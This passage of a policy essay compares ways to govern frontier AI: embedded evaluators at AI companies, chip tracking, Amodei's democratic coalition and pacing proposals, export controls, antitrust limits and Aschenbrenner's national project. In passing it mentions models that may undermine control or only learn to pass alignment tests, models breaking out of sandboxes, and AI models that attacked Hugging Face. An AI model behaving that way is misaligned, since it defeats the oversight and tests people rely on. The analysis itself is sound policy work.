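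METR published a second document that day, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The access let the public hear about a disagreement it would otherwise have missed, though outsiders can't see enough to judge who is right.

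OpenAI has been more cautious. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to see whether models try to undermine attempts to control them. Apollo has the right to publicly disclose the limits OpenAI set. Transluce gets six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

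OpenAI's pilots look much more restrictive than what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, but agreed that they fell short of the promise.

Anthropic likens its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison makes METR look more independent than it is, because bank examiners work for the state and a bank cannot dismiss them. Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has authority only as long as Anthropic allows it, and has close social ties to the companies. METR acknowledges the ties.

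Money is less of an obstacle than independence. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, seven times what Congress allowed CAISI for 2024. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture announced that they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation. Together that is at least $400 million a year, nearly as much as the IAEA's regular budget. But Anthropic would be paying for its own evaluation, and it admits that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be allowed to see.

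| Body | Who does the work | Sees unreleased models? | How it gets information |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 outside experts | No | Published research and company disclosures |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | Yes | Agreements with companies |
| CAISI | A smaller team in a standards agency | Yes | Agreements with companies |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff | Not as of right | Law, for models on the EU market |
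| METR | Six researchers inside Anthropic, and others | Yes | Agreements with companies |

The UN has the least technical capacity, but the US government is not far ahead of a nonprofit, which depends on the companies' consent.

### Why a training run is hard to check

Nuclear inspectors track a physical material. To make a bomb from uranium, a country must raise the share of one isotope, uranium-235, from 0.7% to about 90%. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of that isotope in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a weapon. Inspectors weigh the containers, seal them and film them. They also wipe surfaces with cloths to collect particles left by enrichment, which can show what a plant has been making.

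Computation leaves no physical traces like those nuclear inspectors look for. A chip that helped train a dangerous model looks the same as one used for weather forecasting, and someone can copy the finished model onto a few drives. AI also has no equivalent of the 25-kilogram threshold that inspectors use for highly enriched uranium. The usual substitute, a threshold based on the number of training operations, goes out of date as algorithms improve.

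Satellites can find the giant sites where companies train frontier models, but a much smaller cluster could reach the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations and pass for an ordinary data centre. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a thousand of them would reach the limit in about a month. They would use roughly as much electricity as a thousand American homes.

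Inspectors who know where the chips are have better options. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a model from Google's DeepMind. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the company for the records of the training that produced them. They would then repeat short stretches of that training to see whether the fingerprints matched.

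Inspecting only a sample of chips keeps the cost down. If a company hides a forbidden run on 1% of its chips and inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss every chip used for the run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

But the method works only on chips the inspectors know about. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The method also works only if companies cannot fake the records. Under proof-of-learning, a related scheme from 2021, developers would save intermediate versions of a model as evidence of how they had trained it. Researchers soon found ways to forge that evidence with less computation than honest training takes.

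Engineers have suggested building the checks into hardware. Researchers at the RAND Corporation described chips that could connect at high speed only to a small, fixed group of other chips, which would be enough to run a model but not to train a very large one. Nvidia has built software that can estimate a chip's location, but customers choose whether to install it. These ideas require new chips or the cooperation of owners, and millions of older chips are already in use.

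Tracking new AI chips from the factory, as the MIRI draft requires, would be much easier than finding every uranium mine. Uranium deposits are scattered around the world, while a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced AI chips.

An overseer could check how much computation went into a model long before anyone could certify that the model was safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them. METR's uncertainty at Anthropic supports this, since its researchers had almost everything an inspector could ask for.

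### How the IAEA learned its job

The IAEA began in July 1957 without any inspectors. It had little to inspect until Japan asked it for uranium, which it agreed to supply under safeguards in 1959. Its board approved the first general rules in 1961, covering only small reactors, and the first inspection took place in 1962 at a research reactor in Norway. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the agency far more to inspect from 1970. Inspectors still did not discover Iraq's secret nuclear programme until 1991, and wiping surfaces for nuclear particles became routine only after that.

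The IAEA now has about 2,500 staff, including roughly 300 inspectors, who cover more than 1,300 sites. Its regular budget is over €400 million a year, and more than a third of that pays for safeguards. This suggests that a lack of skill at the start is a poor reason to reject an international body, because skill grows with money and practice. The time it takes to build that skill is a better reason. An AI agency founded in 2027 that learned at the IAEA's speed would carry out its first inspection in 2032 and might miss a determined cheat until about 2061.

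Chemical weapons inspectors started much faster. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and set up a commission that year to prepare for it. The commission hired and trained inspectors while countries were still ratifying the treaty. The convention came into force in April 1997, and the inspectors made their first visits that June.

Governments could prepare for an AI treaty in the same way, by training inspectors now and trying out methods like Shavit's in data centres whose owners agree. A new agency could also borrow expertise, as the IAEA does when it sends samples to laboratories in its member states. This would be harder for AI, because American companies would object to Chinese analysts testing their unreleased models, and China would have good reason to distrust experts lent by the US government after the spying scandal over the Iraq inspections.

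## How is a coalition of democracies meant to keep AI safe?

A global AI inspectorate would need American and Chinese specialists to trust one another with their most valuable models. A coalition of democracies avoids that difficulty by leaving China out, at least to begin with. Allied states would share AI technology and safety rules, and deny the technology to rivals. Dario Amodei has developed the idea further than anyone else. In 2024 he wanted the democracies to build powerful AI quickly and get ahead, but by September 2026 he also wanted them to slow down.

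### The entente

Amodei first described an "entente" of democracies in an October 2024 essay about the benefits of AI. The members would secure their supply of chips, scale up their AI quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. Their lead would give them both a stick, "robust military superiority" (quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*), and a carrot, a share of AI's benefits for countries that supported the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accepted, the worst adversaries would become isolated and would eventually do better to stop competing.

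He likened the carrot to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer at the UN to share peaceful nuclear technology. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe had used the same precedent three months earlier in *Chips for Peace* (2024), which proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and use tools such as export controls to stop non-members from undercutting them. Eisenhower's speech is an odd model for a coalition that excludes its main rival, because the speech led to the IAEA, which the Soviet Union joined at the start.

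O'Keefe's plan began with safety rules for its own members, which the entente lacked. The entente offered protection against a tyranny armed with AI, on the assumption that the democracies could control their own AI.

### A lead, then rules

In its May policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It thought the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when it expected AI to transform economies and armies.

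The paper describes two versions of that year. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls, and China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the gaps remain, Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, and cheap Chinese data centres spread across poorer countries.

Anthropic also argued that an American lead makes AI safer. In a close race, it said, companies would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It supported safety talks with Chinese experts but thought they would go best if America was far ahead. Yet its three recommendations were to tighten chip controls, stop Chinese companies from copying American models, and promote American AI abroad, none of which would have required an American company to do anything about safety.

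Amodei filled that gap a month later in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks, had convinced him that the risks had arrived and that transparency rules were no longer enough. He wanted governments to regulate frontier models somewhat like aircraft, with mandatory tests and the power to block a release.

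He also set six goals for the coalition. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their rules on AI risks, spread AI's benefits, and defend one another against hostile AI. They would have to reject AI-powered repression, and they would cooperate on economic policy if AI put many people out of work.

This coalition would have no headquarters or inspectors, and each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. It would have few of a UN body's problems with vetoes and hostile blocs, but the plan gives it no way to make a member resume testing its models if it stopped.

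### Slowing down

In January 2026, Amodei still thought slowing AI was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) describes Amodei's September essay as a reversal of that view.

Amodei said he changed his mind because of the attack on Hugging Face and because AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer. The speedup came mainly from AI systems helping to build their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. He thought a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He argued that an extra year or two spent studying capable models could now greatly reduce the risk.

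The coalition became the second step of a three-step plan. The first step puts outside evaluators inside each company, and the third is talks with authoritarian governments. In *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, the investor and newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei wants the slowdown to work through regulation of every American frontier company, so that none loses business by being careful. Amodei prefers "checkpoints" tied to what a model can do over limits on computation, which he thinks companies could game more easily. For example, a model able to break out of common sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test AI, would need certified evidence of good alignment before release.

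The democracies could slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian states allowed. The same essay therefore recommended that Washington keep chips from China and crack down on smuggling. Amodei's ideas for a deal with Beijing ranged from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which he thought feasible, to a full pause, which he thought unlikely any time soon.

David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objected that the companies cannot be responsible for restraining themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race it wanted to slow. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was very worried, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also argued that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

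Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), partly met this objection by proposing five principles for legislation: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026) points out that the government could now block a training run inside a company as well as a release, which Parekh likens to a licence to train. Anthropic has already adopted a version of the speed limit, waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones.

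The power over training matters because the June plan would only have let a regulator block releases. It would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved internally.

The coalition became less prominent in Amodei's November proposals. Most of them were for American law, though he means the principles to apply to other countries too. In September he had described global coordination as a task for the United States and other democratic governments. In November he described it as the United States working with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He still called a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

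### Keeping chips from rivals

Governments can withhold chips more easily than any other ingredient of AI, because only a few companies, mostly in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Ideas are harder to contain because researchers publish them and change jobs. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up in AI.

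The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, but the policy has wavered. Within a week of Chhabra's testimony in December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds.

Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computation as China's AI industry. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut computing needs threefold each year. If that continues, developers with an eleventh of the computation would need a little over two years to match what the leaders can do today, and less if their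 own supply of chips grew.

If the chip controls work, they reduce the risk that an authoritarian government will use superior AI to dominate other countries or make its rule at home permanent. They also leave fewer developers near the frontier, so a slowdown needs fewer participants. They do nothing to prevent an accident inside the coalition. For example, they don't restrict the American company whose models attacked Hugging Face.

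Rivals also get around the controls. Anthropic's paper describes how US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. American law did not stop them, because it covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet.

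Chinese companies have also copied American models by distillation, training their own models on answers collected through thousands of fake accounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei is backing three chip bills: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

The controls make it harder to get China to cooperate on safety. China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei accepted that cooperation with China would eventually be needed while proposing to hold China back. The criticism is fair, though Amodei could reply that the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while restricting trade in technology.

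The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to a belief that whoever first builds AI with general human abilities will win a lasting strategic advantage. Chinese leaders who share that belief have a strong reason to build their own chips, however much it costs. Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began and still makes few advanced ones.

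Companies that sell AI have a commercial interest in the coalition strategy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with freely downloadable Chinese models, and chip controls hurt those competitors. Anthropic's arguments may still be right, but its interest is a good reason to look for evidence from other sources.

### Sharing chips with friends

Coalition members would trade chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other. An ally that can buy the best American chips has less reason to buy Chinese ones or spend heavily on its own supply chain. A member that depends on shared chips is also more likely to enforce export controls, because it would lose access if it let chips leak outside the coalition.

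Putting more chips in more countries would also let more companies train frontier models and give spies more data centres to steal them from. Amodei's testing law would require developers to protect their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, but one careless member of the coalition could still let a model be stolen. Smugglers already route servers through third countries, and they would have more countries to choose from.

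### Testing to a common standard

The safety proposals in Amodei's June essay are most detailed on testing. A qualified third party would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computation in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government licenses and inspects. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against favouritism. Companies would also have to report serious incidents promptly.

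The coalition would try to make these rules compatible across countries. A company could then satisfy several governments with similar tests, and regulators could learn from one another how to measure risks. Police and intelligence agencies would also cooperate against terrorists trying to make biological weapons with AI.

These rules address terrorism and loss of control more directly than chip controls do, but they rely on tests that government institutes are still learning to run consistently. They also apply only to companies that member countries can regulate.

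According to Anthropic's May paper, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and in tests, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused requests related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons much less often than leading American models did. Chinese developers often publish their model weights, so a user in a member country can download a model and remove any safeguards it has. A coalition could ban companies from selling such a model, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

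### Who gets in

Amodei wants the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying out to keep growing. The plan follows the logic of Nordhaus's climate club, with chips as the main benefit. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit countries that Amodei described in June as "less naturally aligned but prepared to meet the coalition's standards". He would like the whole world to join eventually.

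Starting with willing governments is meant to prevent weak rules, because reluctant ones cannot weaken a standard written before they joined. The admission test also protects against capture, since a government that wanted to use AI to spy on dissidents would have to give that up before it got a say.

The plan does not explain who would judge whether a country met the standard for membership. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States, which include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. The United States has not adopted all of these safeguards, so a strict judge might refuse to admit it, even though it designs most of the chips. A lenient judge would let in governments that promised reform to get chips. Members are unlikely to expel an important ally that broke its promises.

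Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, attacks the entente as a simple story of good democracies against bad autocracies. It points out that Amodei would strengthen the American military under a president the magazine considers dangerous. Amodei worries about this too, and part of the June essay describes how a government could use AI to seize power over its own citizens. But his safeguards are laws, and the government he wants to restrain would have to pass and obey them. Tegmark goes further in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that the entente is against America's own security interests.

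### Letting China join

In May 2026 OpenAI proposed an international body on AI that China could join, and in July Altman suggested a US-led forum on similar terms.

A body that includes China could set up incident reporting between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, and might one day arrange inspections in both. A club of democracies could only ask China for these things. But democracies that joined the wider body would give up some control over the agenda, and they could hardly admit China as a full partner while denying it chips. Amodei's coalition uses chips to reward members, so OpenAI's would have to offer China something else, or persuade Chinese leaders that they need protection from AI accidents as much as Americans do.

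The American-led forum that Altman proposed is a compromise between a UN body and a closed alliance. It might reassure people in Washington who fear that China would capture a UN body, but it gives Beijing little reason to join. China founded its own AI organisation in the same month that Altman made his proposal. But China signed the non-binding Bletchley declaration, so a forum limited to discussion might attract it.

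Altman's ideas about limits are also vaguer than Amodei's. On the day Amodei published his November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with the limits rising only as safeguards are shown to work. As Parekh notes, they did not propose a government role, a waiting period or enforcement.

### A coalition without safety rules

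The US government already leads a coalition built around chips, called Pax Silica. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, organised it. *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, a favourable account, celebrates Israel and Qatar joining within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, after diplomats had struggled for decades to bring them together.

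Pax Silica gives its members reliable suppliers and a place in an American network, and in return they help keep critical technology out of unfriendly hands. It is not a safety coalition, since it rejects restrictive rules on AI and does not require anyone to test models. It is also not a coalition of democracies, because one member, Qatar, is a monarchy with no elected government.

Pax Silica shows that countries will join a coalition for the sake of chips, as Amodei hopes. It also shows how easily a government can adopt the parts of his plan that favour American industry and leave out the rest. The Trump administration likes selling American AI to allies and, with some exceptions, denying the best of it to China, but it dislikes binding safety rules. If it adopted only the parts it likes, the lead over China would grow, while the risk of losing control of American models would stay the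 same or rise as developers built faster.

Turning Pax Silica into what Amodei wants would mean adding a testing requirement that its members did not agree to. A future administration could try, and it would at least have something it could threaten to withhold from members that refused.

### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, days after Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, citing national security. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. American export law has long treated the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, and the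 order extended this approach to a new kind of product.

Anthropic took both models offline to comply. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, called the order a major escalation in the company's dispute with the Trump administration. The order lasted about three weeks. Parekh writes that it was based on a report of a way to bypass the models' safeguards, and that outside experts said the same weakness affected every frontier model.

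The order made no exception for allies, covering even the other six members of the G7 despite their intelligence ties with Washington, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* reports that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported that Europeans saw the loss of access as a "wake-up call", and The News International reported that French and German intelligence agencies were working with European AI companies instead.

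This weakens Amodei's plan, which depends on allies believing that membership will bring them the best technology. If Britain cannot count on keeping access, a smaller country has even less reason to accept burdensome rules in exchange for it. Allies that lose confidence will build their own models. Some of the companies building them may be less careful than Anthropic, and each would be another party that has to agree to any slowdown.

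The order kept the model legal for Americans, so it is hard to defend as a safety measure. If an unsafe model is as dangerous in London as in Beijing, that would justify taking it away from everyone. A common testing system would have handled the case better, because British and American testers could have examined the same report and decided together.

Amodei's November essay may reflect this experience. He asked for a defined administrative process before the government blocks a model, to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. No American law can guarantee allies this protection, since a later administration could still use its export powers against them. Only a treaty or years of restraint would give them much assurance.

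### Can companies agree to slow down?

Under Amodei's plan, companies in democracies would coordinate the pace of AI development, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict their output. A joint slowdown comes close to such an agreement. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Private parties who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

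AI companies have worried for some time that working with competitors would attract regulators' attention. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes this concern and notes that Anthropic had asked for guidance on what cooperation is allowed. OpenAI's charter promises that the company will stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AI with general human abilities first.

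A contributor to Lawfare, an American legal publication, argued that real or perceived legal uncertainty discourages cooperation on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. A leading developer had said it expected to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did the same, which is the kind of bargain lawyers warn against.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, because companies that independently reach the same decision break no law. Still, the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against speaking publicly about a slowdown.

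Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both are partly right. A company can test its own models, let in outside evaluators and report incidents without anyone's permission, and the White House accord mostly covered such steps. But a limit on how fast all the companies may advance needs legal protection. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

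Legislation would solve most of the antitrust problem. If Congress required every frontier company to pass the same checkpoints, the companies would not need an agreement with each other. American law also generally protects companies that lobby for legislation together. This is another advantage of Amodei's turn towards Congress in November, although any bill would need the signature of a president who opposes robust regulation. Other democracies also have competition laws, so a coalition-wide slowdown would need similar legislation, or at least guidance, in Brussels, London and elsewhere.

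### What outsiders would get

Jordan Ryan, a former UN official, welcomed Amodei's call for binding rules at home but thought his international plan much weaker. Writing the day after the order against Anthropic, Ryan made three main objections.

On verification, Ryan objects that inspectors need access to wherever the risks are, and a coalition can inspect only its own members. A catastrophe that began outside the coalition would still reach them. His model is the IAEA, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends.

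Amodei's best reply is that most of the risk currently comes from inside the coalition. American companies build the most capable models, so good testing rules within the coalition would cover the models most likely to cause a catastrophe in the next year or two. His third step, talks with authoritarian governments, is meant to cover the rest. This reply weakens as Chinese developers catch up. If they were only a few months behind, they would soon build models that could also cause a catastrophe.

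Ryan also doubts that a closed group can write rules others will regard as legitimate, since people are more willing to follow rules they helped shape. Amodei would answer that nobody has to join, members keep their sovereignty, and membership is open. The Montreal Protocol supports him up to a point, because it also began with a small group and spread to the rest of the world. But it gave later members a real say in its decisions and helped poorer ones with their costs. Amodei has not proposed giving later members a vote or creating a fund for poorer ones.

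Ryan's remaining objection concerns developing countries. The June essay mentions them once, as recipients of benefits the coalition might choose to distribute, such as faster approval of new medicines. Yet many have weak hospitals and poorly defended computer networks, so an engineered disease or an AI-driven cyberattack could hurt them most. The 2024 entente was harsher because it tied the benefits to support for the coalition's strategy. Sharing AI more generously would answer part of the objection, but a country that receives cheap AI still has no influence over how carefully companies elsewhere test it.

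Ryan proposes that the UN General Assembly begin work on verifying frontier AI, that the most exposed states help set the testing standards, and that negotiators draw on decades of arms control. He would give a body that extends beyond any one coalition the power to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them.

The first three could start without American consent, since the Assembly can outvote the United States, as it did in the vote on the scientific panel's members. Giving a wider body power over American models would need the US government's agreement, which the Trump administration has ruled out. Ryan and Amodei are closer on verification than they were in June, because Amodei has now raised it at the Security Council.

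## How is a national project meant to keep AI safe?

Amodei's coalition would leave frontier AI in private hands and ask governments to regulate it. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow for superintelligence. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he calls it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a startup develop superintelligence. He expects the government to step in with a national project, in which it runs or closely directs frontier AI development. This is mainly a forecast, but he also thinks a national project is the only sane option, and much of his argument is about safety.

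### Aschenbrenner's plan

The plan starts with protection against theft, because if China could copy the model weights, a lead would be worthless and China could run the model with whatever precautions it liked. Aschenbrenner wants extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection for data centres. He doubts that any private company could manage this against a determined Chinese effort. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure a national project, describes all the frontier laboratories as almost certainly penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party.

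The government would then bring the leading laboratories together. Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the state, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, though he does not insist on nationalisation. The companies would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. He suggests Senate confirmation for the senior officials, because even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs. He expected the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028.

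The merger also has a safety purpose. When several companies compete, one that stops to investigate a worrying result loses ground unless the others agree to stop too. A single project could stop without first getting other companies to agree.

Next, the project has to reach superintelligence well ahead of its rivals. *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, argues that the greatest danger is a close race, in which each side abandons caution for fear that the other will get there first. Aschenbrenner (2024) thinks that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend, is a solvable problem. But he fears that it could go badly wrong in an intelligence explosion, when recursive self-improvement might fit a decade of progress into a year.

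A lead over rivals would give the project time to work on alignment. Aschenbrenner would assign the first AI systems as good as human researchers to that work. In case they failed, he would keep the strongest models on computers cut off from the outside world. He imagines the project's leaders considering a three-month delay to the next training run because their alignment measurements look ambiguous, then learning that China has stolen the weights. Leaders with good security and a year's lead could delay for three months, though they might not choose to.

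The United States would offer terms to the rest of the world only then. Close allies would have joined earlier, following the model of the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other. Other countries, including non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not attack them with superintelligence. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses.

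The Quebec Agreement is a discouraging precedent for allies. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, which then built its own bomb.

Aschenbrenner is confident that startups would handle safety worse than a government project, but not that the project would handle it competently. He recalls that early in American atomic research, Enrico Fermi got only $6,000, and that for months a US committee ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible.

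### Why a treaty would have to wait

Aschenbrenner argues that an early treaty would be too easy to break out of. If the two sides are closely matched, each knows that the other could secretly start an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive military advantage within months, so even a government that wanted to keep its word would be tempted to cheat first.

Cheating mattered less in nuclear arms control. During the Cold War, a superpower that hid a hundred extra warheads still faced thousands in return, so it gained little and the other side had time to respond. On Aschenbrenner's assumptions, a country that cheats on an AI agreement could win the race outright. Once one side has a clear lead, however, the others can no longer hope to overtake it by cheating, and the leader can enforce the agreement.

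Aschenbrenner's argument against a treaty depends on a country being able to break out of it quickly and in a way that is hard to detect. If a breakout took a year and an enormous data centre, satellites could spot it and the other side could resume its work. The MIRI draft treaty tries to create such a delay by capping training runs and tracking chips. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strongest against a treaty without good verification, which is the only kind anyone could sign today.

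### What Washington has done

Aschenbrenner predicted that a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, would help push Washington into a national project. The attack on Hugging Face roughly fit that description. The US government had taken some steps resembling parts of the plan before the attack and has taken more since, but it has not merged the laboratories or taken charge of training.

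In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities).

A year later Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission, which the White House compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But its purpose, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use*, is to speed up scientific discovery and strengthen American leadership in AI. The Department of Energy runs it, linking the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI tools. The mission leaves companies to build general-purpose frontier models and has almost nothing to do with the risk of losing control of AI.

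In May 2026, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had put speed ahead of guardrails. CAISI, the department's small testing centre, can do only a limited amount of this testing.

Later that month Trump postponed a broader order on advanced AI after the White House had invited company executives to the signing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). He signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers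 can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The abandoned May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing system.

The order is mainly about cybersecurity, so it would not cover a model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking. The government might also learn nothing about a model kept for internal use. One provision would still help if an AI system escaped. It requires the Treasury and the security agencies to set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes, and neither rogue AI agents nor foreign spies can exploit a flaw once it is patched.

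The government also gained a say in who receives new models first. Participating developers choose their trusted partners together with federal officials, who want operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, banks and utilities, to have powerful models before criminals do. This is sensible as a defence, but it also lets officials favour some organisations over others. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the result a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's best models, which gave other companies a reason to hesitate before refusing to cooperate.

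In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the rules private and that smaller companies complained. It makes sense to keep the details of a hacking test secret, but because the rules are private, the public can't tell whether they cover loss of control.

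The step closest to Aschenbrenner's first is a national security memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June. According to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), it is meant to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies, and it tells them to protect frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries. It also calls for AI systems that people can steer and control, but this applies to the government's own systems and does not limit what a company may train.

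### The Super Intelligence Force

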